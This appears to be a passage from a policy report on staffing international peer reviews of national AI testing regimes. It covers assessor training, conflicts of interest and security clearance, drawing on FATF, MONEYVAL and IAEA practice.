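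Among trainees in Hong Kong, 黃 noticed that those from countries where English is not the main language often had sharp ideas but couldn't fully express them. The organisers of a 2025 course in Shenzhen provided Russian interpretation, according to the IMF's *Joint Assessor Training*. An AI course would probably have the same language problem, and its best evaluator could be a trainee who says little.

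### How many people take the course

Classes usually have 30 to 45 people. A course in Helsinki in January 2024 had 44 experts from 26 countries (MONEYVAL, 2024). Between February and July 2026, four courses alone trained 145 people. The Eurasian Group (EAG) trained 34 in Astana, and MONEYVAL trained 37 in Monaco (MONEYVAL, 2026). MONEYVAL and FATF then trained 45 in Ostia, near Rome (MONEYVAL, 2026), and EAG trained another 29 in Moscow (EAG, 2026).

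Not all trainees will assess a country. 黃 recommends that Taiwan keep sending people partly because they learn what assessors look for, which helps when Taiwan itself is assessed. The EAG says its Moscow trainees may serve as assessors, reviewers or experts for their own governments. An AI course would offer the same benefit, so even governments that can't spare anyone for assessments might send someone.

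The IMF tells applicants to expect three months of full-time work when they assess a country, spread over 14 months and including three to five weeks of travel. The instructors in Hong Kong advised trainees to arrange this with their employers before accepting an assignment.

### Busan and the update courses

FATF also teaches the standards themselves. In November 2020 it opened a training institute in Busan, South Korea, where secretariat staff work full-time on training. According to FATF, they concentrate on the Standards Training Course, an intermediate course for officials who already know something about the standards and want to improve their own country's system. Beginners can start with an online introduction that takes six to eight hours. Someone new to the subject could take the introduction, then the Standards Training Course and finally the assessor course. In October 2023 FATF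 approved training in Busan for the experts who monitor countries with serious failings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Intelligence Unit Attends International Anti-Money Laundering Organization General Assembly*.

Experienced assessors take a shorter course when the rules change. In September 2025, 42 of them spent three days online with instructors from FATF and MONEYVAL. They practised writing "key recommended actions", the priority tasks a country receives under the new round's rules (MONEYVAL, 2025). APG's *Upcoming Training Dates* (2026) lists a similar online course for May 2026. The Ottawa trainees needed an update before they had assessed anyone, because FATF was about to start a new round under revised rules.

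AI assessors would need refresher training more often than FATF assessors, because methods for testing models can change within months, while FATF's rounds last about six years. A lawyer could probably catch up in three days, but an evaluator who had not tested a model for two years might need several weeks of practice.

### Whether anyone fails

Because FATF considers performance on the course when it chooses teams, a trainee who only just passes may never receive an invitation.

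MONEYVAL's *Revised Rules of procedure For the 6th round of mutual evaluations* (2026) has the clearest rules on candidates who fail. Every member must nominate a minimum number of candidates. MONEYVAL can find a candidate ineligible for the course or, after it, for appointment. If this leaves a member below its minimum, the member must nominate someone else.

It is harder to say how often this happens, because the organisers announce how many people attended but not how many passed. Open failures may be rare, since the secretariats depend on governments to lend staff for free and would find it awkward to tell a ministry that its nominee wasn't good enough. It is much easier to leave the person on the list and choose somebody else.

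When an assessor's draft for a MONEYVAL evaluation falls below the minimum quality, the secretariat informs the head of the delegation, who must try to get a better one delivered within two weeks. This might work for a badly written chapter on bank supervision, but it would not help much if an AI assessor had misunderstood a cyber test, because two weeks is too short to learn how to judge one.

### Courses for IRRS reviewers and safeguards inspectors

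The IAEA's courses for IRRS reviewers follow the same idea as FATF's. One course at the agency's headquarters brought together 38 experts from nuclear and radiation regulators in 29 countries. They simulated interviews with a host's officials, held team meetings, wrote observations and drafted a mission report. They also discussed what belongs in a recommendation and what belongs in a suggestion. The IAEA says those who completed the course successfully will likely be invited to review a country.

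The trainees on an earlier course came from regulators in 32 countries and were nominated by their governments. One was a commissioner of the French Nuclear Safety Authority, a post near the top of a large regulator. Andrej Stritar, then head of Slovenia's regulator, was an instructor and had taken part in missions to Japan, China and several other countries, according to the IAEA.

CTED does much of its selection when it hires. Any of its experts who joined a FATF team would presumably have to pass an assessor course first, as all FATF assessors must.

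Safeguards inspectors need longer training because their work is more technical and includes installing seals and cameras. In 2001, new inspectors took a ten-week introductory course that the IAEA had designed for people with different levels of education and experience. Its length may have changed since. Another older IAEA account, from when the agency had 250 inspectors, describes months of training before the first inspection.

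The IAEA also runs a traineeship for people from developing countries who might later become inspectors. The IAEA says it began in 1983 and is aimed especially at states with little or no nuclear industry. The next one starts in February 2027 and lasts about eight months, according to the IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026). It has up to nine places. Applicants need good English and a degree in a relevant science or engineering subject, and two years' work experience is desirable. Trainees study basic nuclear physics, radiation protection and how nuclear facilities operate, and get an introduction to safeguards. They receive about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 a month after that, or roughly €17,000 in all. The IAEA doesn't promise them a job, but they can apply for one in open competition.

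In the table, "missing" again means that no dependable information is available.

| | FATF assessor course | IRRS reviewer course | Safeguards traineeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 days, after about half a day online | Missing | About 8 months |
| Entry requirement | Experience in the field, such as prosecution or supervision | A job at a nuclear or radiation regulator | A degree in science or engineering |
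| Exercise | Assess a fictional country | Simulate a mission | Work experience in Vienna and at nuclear facilities |
| Test | Online test beforehand; performance during the course affects selection | Successful completion; form of the test missing | Selection committee before entry; final test missing |
| First assignment | Assessor or reviewer, if chosen | Reviewer, if invited | None guaranteed |

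### Whether the courses teach only procedure

The courses for peer reviewers seem to teach mostly procedure. 黃 reports that the organisers of the Hong Kong course assumed a basic knowledge of the 40 Recommendations and spent the week on how to apply them. The IMF asks for operational experience, such as investigating money laundering, supervising financial firms or confiscating the proceeds of crime. Everyone on the IAEA's course for IRRS reviewers already worked for a regulator.

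Some training does cover the substance of the standards. The *Assessor Mentorship Programme* of the CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, teaches assessors to judge whether a country stops criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts. The Busan course also covers substance, and the instructors in Hong Kong explained some of it, such as that "without delay" in the rules on terrorist sanctions means within 24 hours. But this teaching adds to what trainees already know, and a police officer who took all of these courses would still lack a bank supervisor's expertise.

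The safeguards traineeship is the exception, since it teaches the field almost from the beginning. It takes about 35 times as long as the assessor course and has about a fifth as many places. Inspectors measure things themselves, so they may need more technical skill than a reviewer would. But the traineeship is probably still a better guide than any FATF training to how long an AI evaluator would need to train.

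If training for an AI review copied only the FATF course, assessors would know how to interview the head of a testing institute and write up the answers, but many would still be unable to tell a strong test from a weak one.

### What a regulator would have to learn

Some of the knowledge is easy to teach. A regulator can learn in an hour that even if 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 3%. Regulators from medicines agencies may already know this, because statisticians use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in a drug trial. Cyber security inspectors would also bring relevant experience, since many have seen a system pass a weak test and then fail in an attack.

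It takes longer to learn to judge whether testers tried hard enough. A trainee needs to have attacked a model, failed, and then seen a more experienced colleague succeed with a method the trainee had not considered. They also need to have set up a test environment and found out later what was wrong with it. Someone who has only read about such mistakes will recognise the famous ones, but probably not a new one in another country's records.

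Courses in AI evaluation have begun to appear. The International Programme on AI Evaluation advertised a free 150-hour course for 40 people in 2026. It planned online teaching from February to April and a week in Valencia in May. Small teams would also design and run an original evaluation study with help from mentors. The organisers wanted graduate students and people who might later hold decision-making positions.

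The course takes 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. It could cover most of the classroom part of an evaluator's training, and the team project would give participants some practice. But a course for the public can't easily show them how testers work on an unreleased model with a launch date approaching. The intake is also small for this purpose. If a quarter of the participants were government officials, the course would train ten officials a year, and some would have no interest in reviewing other countries.

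### An illustrative training path

The path below is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. It is for regulators with some technical background who would help judge a testing body. Lawyers and other regulators on the team would need only the one-week assessor course, with perhaps two extra days on reading evaluation reports.

| Stage | Length | People who start | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
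| Entry test | 1 day | 40 | Answer questions on statistics, programming and a short evaluation report |
| Classroom course | 4 weeks | 28 | Run and criticise tests on open-weight models |
| Placement | 5 months | 24 | Help with at least two evaluations at an institute or third-party evaluator |
| Assessor course | 1 week | 20 | Assess a fictional country, including its testing body |
| Final test | 1 day | 20 | Look for flaws in the records of ten evaluations |
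| First review | Length of the review | 16 | Work beside an experienced evaluator |

Training would take a little over six months per person. This is shorter than the safeguards traineeship, but these trainees would already know how to regulate.

The number of placements would limit how many assessors could be trained. If six organisations each took two trainees at a time, they could host 12 in each half of the year. The first group could join a review after about seven months, and the second at the end of the year. If each trainee took up one day of an evaluator's week, 12 trainees would use the time of 2.4 full-time evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute would lose a very small share of its evaluators' time. An institute with five evaluators would lose 8%, although the trainees might do enough useful work in the later months to make up for it.

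Money would matter less. At the IAEA's rates for safeguards trainees, living costs for 24 people over six months would be about €320,000. The trainees' home regulators would keep paying their salaries, and somebody would also have to pay for flights and computing power.

The final test could be stricter than FATF's, because instructors can know in advance which evaluation records contain a serious mistake, whereas they can disagree about how well a trainee handled an interview. Suppose each of the ten records has an even chance of being flawed, and a trainee must classify at least eight correctly. Someone who guessed would have about a 5% chance of passing ((45 + 10 + 1)/2^10). Requiring trainees to explain each flaw as well would make guessing almost useless.

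Some of the records should come from real tests that went wrong, since examiners can only invent mistakes they have thought of. The faulty Irregular environment that left models with a route to the internet would be a good case. Trainees would see the test settings and the logs from before anyone noticed the problem, and have to find it themselves.

The 16 graduates would be less skilled than someone who had tested frontier models for several years. On their first reviews, they could go through the logs, question the testers and draft findings, while an experienced evaluator decided which findings the evidence supported. The evaluator might be able to do this from home in a week or two instead of joining the whole visit. The best graduates could take over that role after two or three reviews if they kept testing models in between.

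## Conflicts of interest among possible assessors

Even a well-trained assessor can be wrong for a particular review because of a conflict of interest, which arises when a contract, shares or loyalty to a government gives them a reason to prefer one finding over another. The conflict matters even if the assessor never acts on it, because readers of the report cannot check whether they did. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers the study panels of a network of science academies, allegations of bias can undermine a panel's report however competent its members are.

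Conflicts would be harder to avoid in AI than in banking or nuclear safety. Few people have tested a frontier model before its release, and many of them have worked for or with the same handful of companies.

### Loyalty to a state

Suppose a British evaluator joins a review of the United States. Her employer, the AI Security Institute, depends on the goodwill of American companies, and to some extent of the White House, for access to unreleased models. If she concludes that the American testing centre is too small for its job, her institute may lose access to the next model, even if she is right. She would not need instructions from her employer to notice that risk.

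Assessors from rival countries have an incentive to be too harsh. An American official who assessed China's regime would have a commercial and political reason to find it weak, since an unfavorable report could put foreign customers off Chinese models. Even if every criticism were fair, Beijing could dismiss the report by pointing to the official's nationality.

States can also trade favours. For example, a Korean official might assess Japan's regime a year before Korea's own review, when a Japanese official is likely to join the team assessing Korea. Each official would have a reason to go easy on the other's country, and they could do so without ever discussing it.

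MONEYVAL, FATF's European counterpart, has a rule to avoid letting two members supply assessors for each other when both are under evaluation at the same time. The rule would not cover the Korean and Japanese officials, whose reviews are a year apart. For follow-up work, MONEYVAL assigns members to check one another's progress in alphabetical order, with occasional exceptions, so a country can't easily arrange to be checked by a friendly one. An assessed member can make a "principled and reasoned" objection to a particular assessor. The secretariat can then propose someone else but doesn't have to.

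The October 2024 text of FATF's Procedures lets a country under special monitoring join the regional group that monitors such countries, but only for discussions of its own report. FATF won't consider anyone from that country as co-chair until the monitoring ends. Members of these groups act as independent experts. They may ask their own governments for facts about the country concerned and keep those governments informed of its progress, but they may not take instructions from them.

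Rivals could also complain about the assessed country when FATF asks other governments for feedback. FATF shows the country all of this feedback and lets it respond before the assessment team relies on it. An AI review could do the same if, say, a neighbouring state claimed that a regulator had ignored its warnings about a model.

The IAEA gives the host more influence. Its coordinator recruits a mission's leader and deputy leader "in conjunction with the host country". That seems harmless when a country has requested the review to get advice. But if an AI review could lead to closer monitoring or bad publicity, the host would have a strong incentive to push for a sympathetic leader. It would be safer to let the host object to a proposed leader than to let it help choose one.

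### The assessor's employer

An assessor on loan from a national institute may also have to judge work that the institute helped produce. Japan and the United Kingdom took part in the multilingual test of safeguards that Singapore led. If Singapore now used that method for its own tests, a Japanese or British evaluator on its review team would be judging a method that her employer had helped to develop. If she defended it, she might not know whether she did so because it was good or because criticism would embarrass her colleagues.

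FATF requires assessors and reviewers to sign an agreement before they see any confidential document. They must disclose any potential bias or conflict between their role and their "professional or private interests", which is broad enough to cover a joint project, a spouse's job or a public campaign against the country's policy. But this relies on people to recognise their own conflicts, and someone still has to decide whether each one matters.

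FATF chooses reviewers from countries other than the assessors' to avoid conflicts and to involve a wider range of peers. This rule would not be enough for AI, because a Japanese assessor and a British reviewer would satisfy it in the Singapore example and both would still be judging their employers' work. The organisers of an AI review should therefore also check whether the reviewer's employer helped design the test.

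An assessor's employer can also pressure them, sometimes at the request of the assessed state. A minister in the assessed country might telephone a minister in the assessor's country, who would then speak to the head of the assessor's institute. MONEYVAL's rules forbid the assessed country to influence an assessor "through the assessor's national hierarchy". Any contact between the country and the assessor must go through the secretariat or take place in its presence. This protects assessors as well as the report, since an official who gets such a call can cite the rule.

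MONEYVAL also bars the assessed country's external consultants from meetings with assessors and from seeing drafts, though the country may use consultants it employs individually as staff. A government with no AI evaluators of its own might well pay a testing company to prepare its answers. If that company had also lent an employee to the review team, it would be working for both sides. Assessors from such companies should have to disclose work for governments as well as for developers.

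Permanent UN staff, such as those at CTED, work under stricter limits. The UN's Staff Regulations bar them from accepting gifts or payment from a government and require the Secretary-General's approval for outside jobs. Senior staff must also file financial disclosure statements. These rules would work for the few evaluators an AI review body might employ, but not for assessors on loan, whose governments pay their salaries.

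### Evaluators who depend on developers

Third-party evaluators can depend on developers in several ways. A company may rely on developers' fees for its income. A nonprofit that refuses fees may still need free computing credits to run large experiments, and every evaluator needs access to models. If a developer stops sharing its models before release, an evaluator that specialises in pre-release testing loses that work.

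An engineer from Irregular, the Israeli company whose faulty test environment affected four developers in 2026, would have a conflict of interest in a review of the American regime. The review team would have to ask whether the government should have caught the problem sooner, and the engineer would know more about it than anyone else on the team. But he would also be judging the oversight of four of his company's clients, and a harsh report on the government's inaction would draw more attention to his employer's mistake. The team would do better to interview him as a witness than to include him as a reviewer.

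Illinois has written rules for a similar problem in SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

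Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but payment can't depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets this to mean that the fee is the only financial tie the law allows. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted technical experts in frontier model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

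These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in a client or earning a bonus for a clean report, but they would do less about the auditor's incentive to please a client in the hope of being hired again. If an annual audit cost $2 million and the auditor hoped to keep the client for another four years, a harsh report would put $8 million of future income at risk, even though no payment formally depended on the result.

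The law also has auditors work partly on the developer's terms. Auditors must get access to the materials they reasonably need, but DLA Piper notes that they have to follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements. The developer writes these protocols and has good reasons for them, since a careless auditor could leak a model or the details of a dangerous test, but they can also restrict the audit. An auditor allowed to read test logs only on the company's computers, for instance, couldn't easily run a separate analysis or ask an outside specialist for a second opinion.

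Developers must keep the unredacted audit report while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Peer reviewers assessing the American regime in 2031 might therefore ask whether state officials had ever compared an unredacted report with the published version. If nobody had, the officials would be relying on the developer to choose what to redact.

The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors that developers hire. An auditor that could lose its licence would have a reason to resist pressure from a client, though developers would still choose their auditors. Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom made a similar proposal on a panel in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). She wants governments to set the outcomes that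 AI systems must achieve and to authorise independent organisations to verify that they do, and she expects competition among verifiers to improve their tests.

Competition could equally reward the most lenient verifier. Mansbach argues that a verified product would be easier to insure and to defend in court, but a developer could get both benefits from a lenient verifier as long as the government accepted its certificate. Her scheme would therefore depend on how often the government checked the verifiers' work. Those checks would also require experienced evaluators, and a peer review would have to assess whether the government had enough of them.

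### Shares, past jobs and hoped-for jobs

Personal conflicts are often the easiest to understand. A researcher who leaves a developer for a national institute may keep shares in her old company. If she has $1 million in shares and a critical report might lower their value by 5%, an honest report could cost her $50,000, about a quarter of the top salary for non-leadership staff at the British institute. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so she may be unable to remove the conflict quickly. Banning assessors who have small holdings through pension funds, however, would exclude nearly everybody.

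A past job can bias an assessor for or against a former employer. One former employee may trust his old colleagues too readily, while another who left after an argument may expect the worst of them. Both know things about the company that a stranger would take months to learn.

The hope of a future job is the hardest conflict of interest to deal with, because an assessor has nothing to write on a disclosure form until she applies for one. A British evaluator temporarily in public service may expect to look for an industry job next year, and the developer whose test records she is reading now could be among those hiring. Rules could at least require assessors to report job talks as soon as they begin, and to leave the team if the talks are with a developer that the assessed state supervises.

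The European Union and the United Nations have both written independence rules for panels of AI experts, but their rules treat industry differently. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. Under Article 68, its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their panel work. Each member publishes a declaration of interests. The article sets no period after which a former employee of a developer counts as independent, so much depends on how the European Commission, which selects the members, interprets "independent".

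The UN General Assembly allows no more than two of the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to share a nationality or an affiliation. The members must therefore come from at least 20 countries, and no single company or university can dominate the panel, though people from industry may join. Members serve in a personal capacity, and none may be an employee of the UN system.

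Neither panel sends teams to assess governments, and their rules would only partly suit that job. A cap of two people per nationality on a roster of model evaluators would exclude almost all of the British institute's British technical staff. A cap on each review team would be much less restrictive, because a team of five or six would rarely need three people from one country. Publishing declarations of interests would also be a small burden, and it would let an assessed government raise objections before the visit. If the government waited until it had read the draft, other states could reasonably suspect that it objected to the findings.

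### What the remedies would cost in people

The available remedies all use up people or money, and in AI the people are scarcer. In the earlier example, an AI review has 30 member states, but only six can supply an evaluator. The review must staff five reviews a year to cover every state once in six years.

Recusal means that an assessor stays out of a case, or part of one, in which they have a conflict. The simplest version bars assessors from reviewing their own state. When one of the six states with evaluators is under review, the other five can still supply someone, and the rule excludes none of the six from the other 24 reviews. To guard against traded favours, the review body could also bar assessors whose own states are due for review within the next two years, but this would exclude ten states at any time, including on average two of the six. MONEYVAL's narrower rule would exclude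 far fewer, since it only stops two states from assessing each other while both are under evaluation.

An assessor could instead step aside for part of a review. A former Google employee, for example, might leave the room whenever the team discussed Google. This could work if the team had a second evaluator, but otherwise her colleagues would have to judge the most technical evidence about the company without an evaluator. Stepping aside also fits badly with FATF's rule that every assessor contributes to the whole report.

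A cooling-off period keeps people away from a subject for a fixed time after they leave a job. It takes up a larger share of a short stay in public service than of a long one. An evaluator who leaves a developer to spend three years at a national institute could assess other countries for two of those years under a one-year rule, but for only one under a two-year rule. If half of an institute's evaluators had come from developers for three-year stays and their start dates were spread evenly, a one-year rule would make a sixth of all its evaluators unavailable at any time, and a two-year rule would make a third unavailable.

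A cooling-off period after a review would be the obvious way to deal with jobs that assessors hope to get, but it could be the most expensive remedy. Suppose assessors could not join any developer in the assessed state for a year after the report. For a review of the United States, that would rule out most of the companies likely to offer them the highest salaries. An evaluator who might otherwise take a $2 million job would give up about $1.8 million for a few weeks' work abroad, and she could avoid that loss by refusing to take part. A narrower ban, covering only the developers whose confidential test records she had read, would deter fewer people. The review body could also compensate assessors for the wait, but it would need a large budget.

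A review body that uses mixed teams accepts that everyone has ties and picks people whose ties differ. It could pair an evaluator from an ally of the assessed state with one from a rival, and any finding they agreed on would be hard to dismiss as political. Having two evaluators per team would double the number needed each year from five to ten, or from just under one per supplying state to almost two. Pairing works poorly if both evaluators depend on the same developers, because they may share a bias that neither would notice in the other.

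A cheaper version would put one evaluator on the team and have another, from a different country and employer, check the draft from home. MONEYVAL's "scientific experts" play a similar role. They are at most five volunteers with experience as assessors, who advise the members' meetings on how to interpret the standards and whether reports are consistent with one another. They can also serve as assessors or reviewers. Five people could not check every AI report in depth, but they might notice if evaluators from one country were always more lenient towards its allies.

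Pooled funding would rule out almost no assessors and might even add some. States or developers would pay into a common fund, and the review body would use it to hire evaluators, so that no evaluator was paid by the developer whose tests they were judging. MONEYVAL normally requires each member to take part in at least three evaluations during the round, but in exceptional cases a member can instead pay the cost of recruiting, training and using other assessors, under a standard formula. Charging developers would not be new either. According to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois law requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees.

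Money from a common fund would not give evaluators access to models, however. An evaluator paid by the fund would still have a reason to soften criticism of a developer whose goodwill they needed for their next project. A legal right of access, such as the EU AI Office has, would do more to reduce this dependence, because evaluators who used that right would not need the developer's goodwill to get access. Evaluators elsewhere would not benefit.

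### Whether to exclude people from industry

The main argument against excluding everyone who has worked for a developer, which would be the simplest rule, is that it would remove much of the competence a review needs. Mansbach told the February panel that technical expertise is scarce outside the frontier companies, and several leaders of the British institute came from those companies. People who have prepared a model for release know how a launch date shortens a test and which awkward results tend to be cut between the first draft and the published version. An independent team without that knowledge might approve a weak testing body. That mistake could do more harm than a biased assessor, whose colleagues can at least ask for the evidence behind a finding.

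Only a small part of a review requires experience working for an AI developer. Few of the lawyers and regulators who can judge the rest have worked for one, and specially trained regulators could help review the testing body too. Former insiders also tend to share assumptions that a disclosure form won't reveal. If every company gives its testers four weeks before a launch, someone from the industry may consider four weeks normal, whereas a former medicines inspector might ask why the launch couldn't wait.

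The case for excluding people who have worked for an AI developer is convincing for most members of a review team, but not for the person who decides whether the technical findings stand. The best candidates for that role will often have worked for a developer, so an outright ban would be a mistake, at least until more people have learned the work elsewhere.

A better rule would treat current ties more strictly than old ones. Nobody should assess a state's regime while they draw a salary or fees from a developer it supervises, hold a significant number of that developer's shares, or are negotiating a job there. Someone who left a developer more than a year ago could serve if they published a declaration and took no part in findings about their former employer. An evaluator who can't sell her shares would have to wait until she can, even if she is the best person available. Sending her to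 a different country would often not remove the conflict, because the largest developers sell their models in so many countries.

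## Security clearance and access to secret information

The state under review may refuse to show an assessor the evidence even if she has the right skills and no conflict of interest. Much of a review would avoid this problem, since laws, budgets and fines are usually public. But the records of how a government tests AI models can contain classified information, company secrets and findings that would be dangerous if they spread.

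Classified information belongs to the government. If an institute tests whether a model can break into the software that runs the country's power grid, the results could reveal which weaknesses the government knows about and hasn't fixed. Company secrets belong to the developer. The most valuable are usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers also guard their training methods and how their safeguards work. A dangerous finding, such as the exact prompts that make a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen, would remain dangerous even if the government and the developer were both happy to publish it.

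A single test log can contain a weakness known only to the intelligence service, the output of an unreleased model, and a working attack. The government could allow an assessor to read about the weakness, but it might need the developer's permission to show her the output. Even with both permissions, it would not be safe to publish the attack in a report. Assessors can avoid some of these problems by requesting only what they need. For example, they do not need a model's weights to judge whether an institute tested it well.

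### How clearance works

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see its classified information. Officials first check the person's background, usually including any criminal record, debts and foreign ties, and they check more thoroughly for higher levels of clearance. Even with a clearance, a person may see a particular file only if they need it for their work.

Britain's AI Security Institute describes its requirements on its *Careers* page and in job notices such as *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (deadline July 2026). Requirements vary by role, and some roles need no national security vetting. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science, has stricter requirements for a research job that combines AI with offensive cyber security.

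| Check | UK residence usually expected | Where employers ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | None listed | Everyone the AI Security Institute hires, along with a criminal record check |
| Counter Terrorist Check | 2 years or more | The institute strongly prefers candidates who are eligible |
| Security Clearance (SC) | 2 years or more on the careers page, 5 years in the job notice | The institute's security engineers |
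| Developed Vetting (DV) | 10 years or more | The Alan Turing Institute's offensive security researchers, who must be eligible |

The institute sponsors its security engineers for SC, so they don't need it when they apply for the job. But a Korean evaluator who came to London for a two-week review would normally fail every residence test in the table, however trustworthy she was. Even a foreign evaluator who moved to Britain to work at the institute for three years could usually get SC only for the final year under the two-year rule, and not at all under the five-year rule.

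A notice for AI evaluation work on USAJOBS, the US government's job site, lists conditions that include suitability for federal employment, a confidential financial disclosure and drug tests. These relate more to honesty and fitness for public service than to handling secrets. The American testing centre describes the evaluations it leads as unclassified, so a foreign assessor might not need a clearance to read them, but might still need the developers' consent.

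### Why a clearance stops at the border

A security clearance shows that one government trusts a person, but another government has no reason to share that trust. Washington may distrust a Chinese official precisely because Beijing trusts him completely. A government hosting a foreign assessor also didn't carry out the checks behind her clearance and can't tell how thorough they were. If she leaks a secret after going home, the host may have no practical way to punish her.

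Allies often deal with part of this problem by signing agreements on classified information. These usually match the two countries' classification levels and oblige each to protect the other's documents. They may also let each government rely on the other's vetting of its own citizens. NATO members, for example, vet their own nationals for access to the alliance's secrets.

Under such an agreement, the host does not have to repeat the checks, but it can still decide that an assessor has no need to see a file. If the file contains intelligence from a third country, the host will normally also need that country's consent to share it. A French assessor whose clearance Britain recognised might therefore be unable to read a British test that drew on American intelligence.

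If a state accepted only assessors whose clearances it recognised, its reviewers would come mostly from its allies, and its rivals would have good reason to doubt a favourable report. A worldwide review body could try to vet assessors itself, but the United States and China would both have to trust the same vetting office with their secrets, which seems unlikely.

### How FATF and CTED manage without clearances

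FATF relies on confidentiality promises, redaction and secure rooms to protect sensitive information. Under the October 2024 text of its Procedures, a country can black out parts of a document before giving it to the assessors. Everyone involved must keep the material confidential and use it only for the evaluation. They may show it to outsiders only if the assessed country, FATF and, where applicable, the document's author all agree. In an AI review, requiring the author's consent would give a developer a say over who sees the test records it supplied.

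The agreement would need an exception for emergencies. Suppose an assessor reads in a test log that a widely used model can break into hospital networks, and her own country's hospitals are exposed. Under FATF's rule, she couldn't warn anyone at home without the assessed country's consent. An AI agreement should at least name an office she could alert immediately.

The assessed country also has to give the team an office and prevent anyone from using listening or recording devices there, both in meetings with officials and when the assessors talk among themselves. Because that country's government has the most to gain from eavesdropping, an AI team might prefer to save its frankest discussions for after the visit.

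Redaction probably does less harm in financial reviews than it would in AI. A bank supervisor can show that it carried out 200 inspections and imposed 15 fines without naming any bank. FATF's assessors use such statistics and case studies to judge effectiveness. The country under review has to prove that its system is effective, so it takes a risk if it redacts its most important evidence. A cyber test of an AI model is harder to summarise safely, because the details that show whether the test was sound may also help an attacker.

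CTED gives the state control before and after the visit. According to the United Nations, CTED asks for consent through the state's mission to the UN and shares a full draft report within 45 days of the visit. The state has 30 days to comment. After the Counter-Terrorism Committee adopts the report, the state has another 30 days to identify anything it wants kept confidential, and the version for other UN bodies leaves that out.

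By then, however, diplomats from all 15 members of the Security Council have been able to read the report. A state that worried about one of those governments would have to keep the secret from CTED's team or ask CTED to remove it from the draft. Few states would send the results of classified cyber tests through a committee that included a rival.

### Advice on nuclear security

The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) is a closer precedent. It reviews how states protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. It began in 1995 and had carried out 63 missions in 40 countries by November 2014. States ask for these reviews even though they deal with some of the most sensitive information a government has.

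Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the IAEA chooses the team in consultation with the host country and sends the host personal data about each expert. The host confirms the experts before the IAEA issues official invitations. The experts sign a confidentiality undertaking, and the host may ask them to sign a second declaration of its own. During the mission, the host treats all team members as equally trustworthy, so it does not show one expert a file that it withholds from another.

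The host decides what sensitive information to release. The IAEA tells hosts that releasing more will lead to a more thorough evaluation, but accepts that a team may lack the time or access to judge whether a facility's protection works. The team may not be told the "design basis threat" (a description of the attackers the facility must be able to stop), how long the barriers would delay those attackers, or how quickly guards would respond, all of which it needs to work out whether the guards would arrive in time.

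IPPAS teams therefore review how the state evaluates its own protection. They can ask who runs the exercises and how the operator corrects the faults it finds. AI assessors would be in a very similar position if they could question a testing institute about its methods but not read its results. The approach works for IPPAS partly because the teams advise the host rather than audit it, so the host gains little by hiding a weakness it wants help with.

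Outsiders learn much less. The host receives a confidential report about two months after the mission, and the IAEA issues a press release, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. Since 2016 the IAEA has also kept a database of good practices from these missions, which it shares with other states if the host agrees. A similar AI mission could help a government improve its testing, but other countries would have to trust the government's own account of how good the testing was.

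### Refusing an inspector

States can also protect their secrets by controlling which inspectors they admit. A safeguards inspector can work in a country only if the IAEA has designated them for it, and the country can refuse the designation. In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors with rare knowledge of uranium enrichment. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country. He accepted that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this but called it disproportionate.

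The inspectors whose designation Iran withdrew were French and German, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*. The Iranian news agency linked the decision to a move against Tehran on the IAEA's board, sponsored by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Foreign ministry spokesman Nasser Kanaani said that Iran had used its sovereign rights under Article 9 of its safeguards agreement and would keep cooperating with the agency, according to Iran Daily. The four sponsoring countries replied that the withdrawals would undermine the agency's work, in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023).

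Iran weakened the inspections without breaking the formal rules. An AI review would be even easier to weaken this way because it would have so few evaluators. If only six people on a review body could judge a cyber test, a state could remove a third of them by refusing two. A right of refusal should therefore have limits, such as requiring the state to give reasons or to accept a replacement with the same skills.

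Settling objections to assessors early would also help. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, states receive the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of proposed inspectors and must reply on each one within 30 days. An AI review body could circulate its roster in the same way, before anyone knew which assessor would visit which country. A state could still object to someone for political reasons, but would find it harder to target an assessor who had just started asking awkward questions.

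### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has rules for inspecting a site that contains unrelated secrets. Under its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a member state that suspects a violation can request an inspection of a site in another member state. No inspector may come from either state. The inspected state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see there, a procedure called managed access.

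The inspected state can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It can let them enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In exceptional cases it can admit a single inspector to part of the site.

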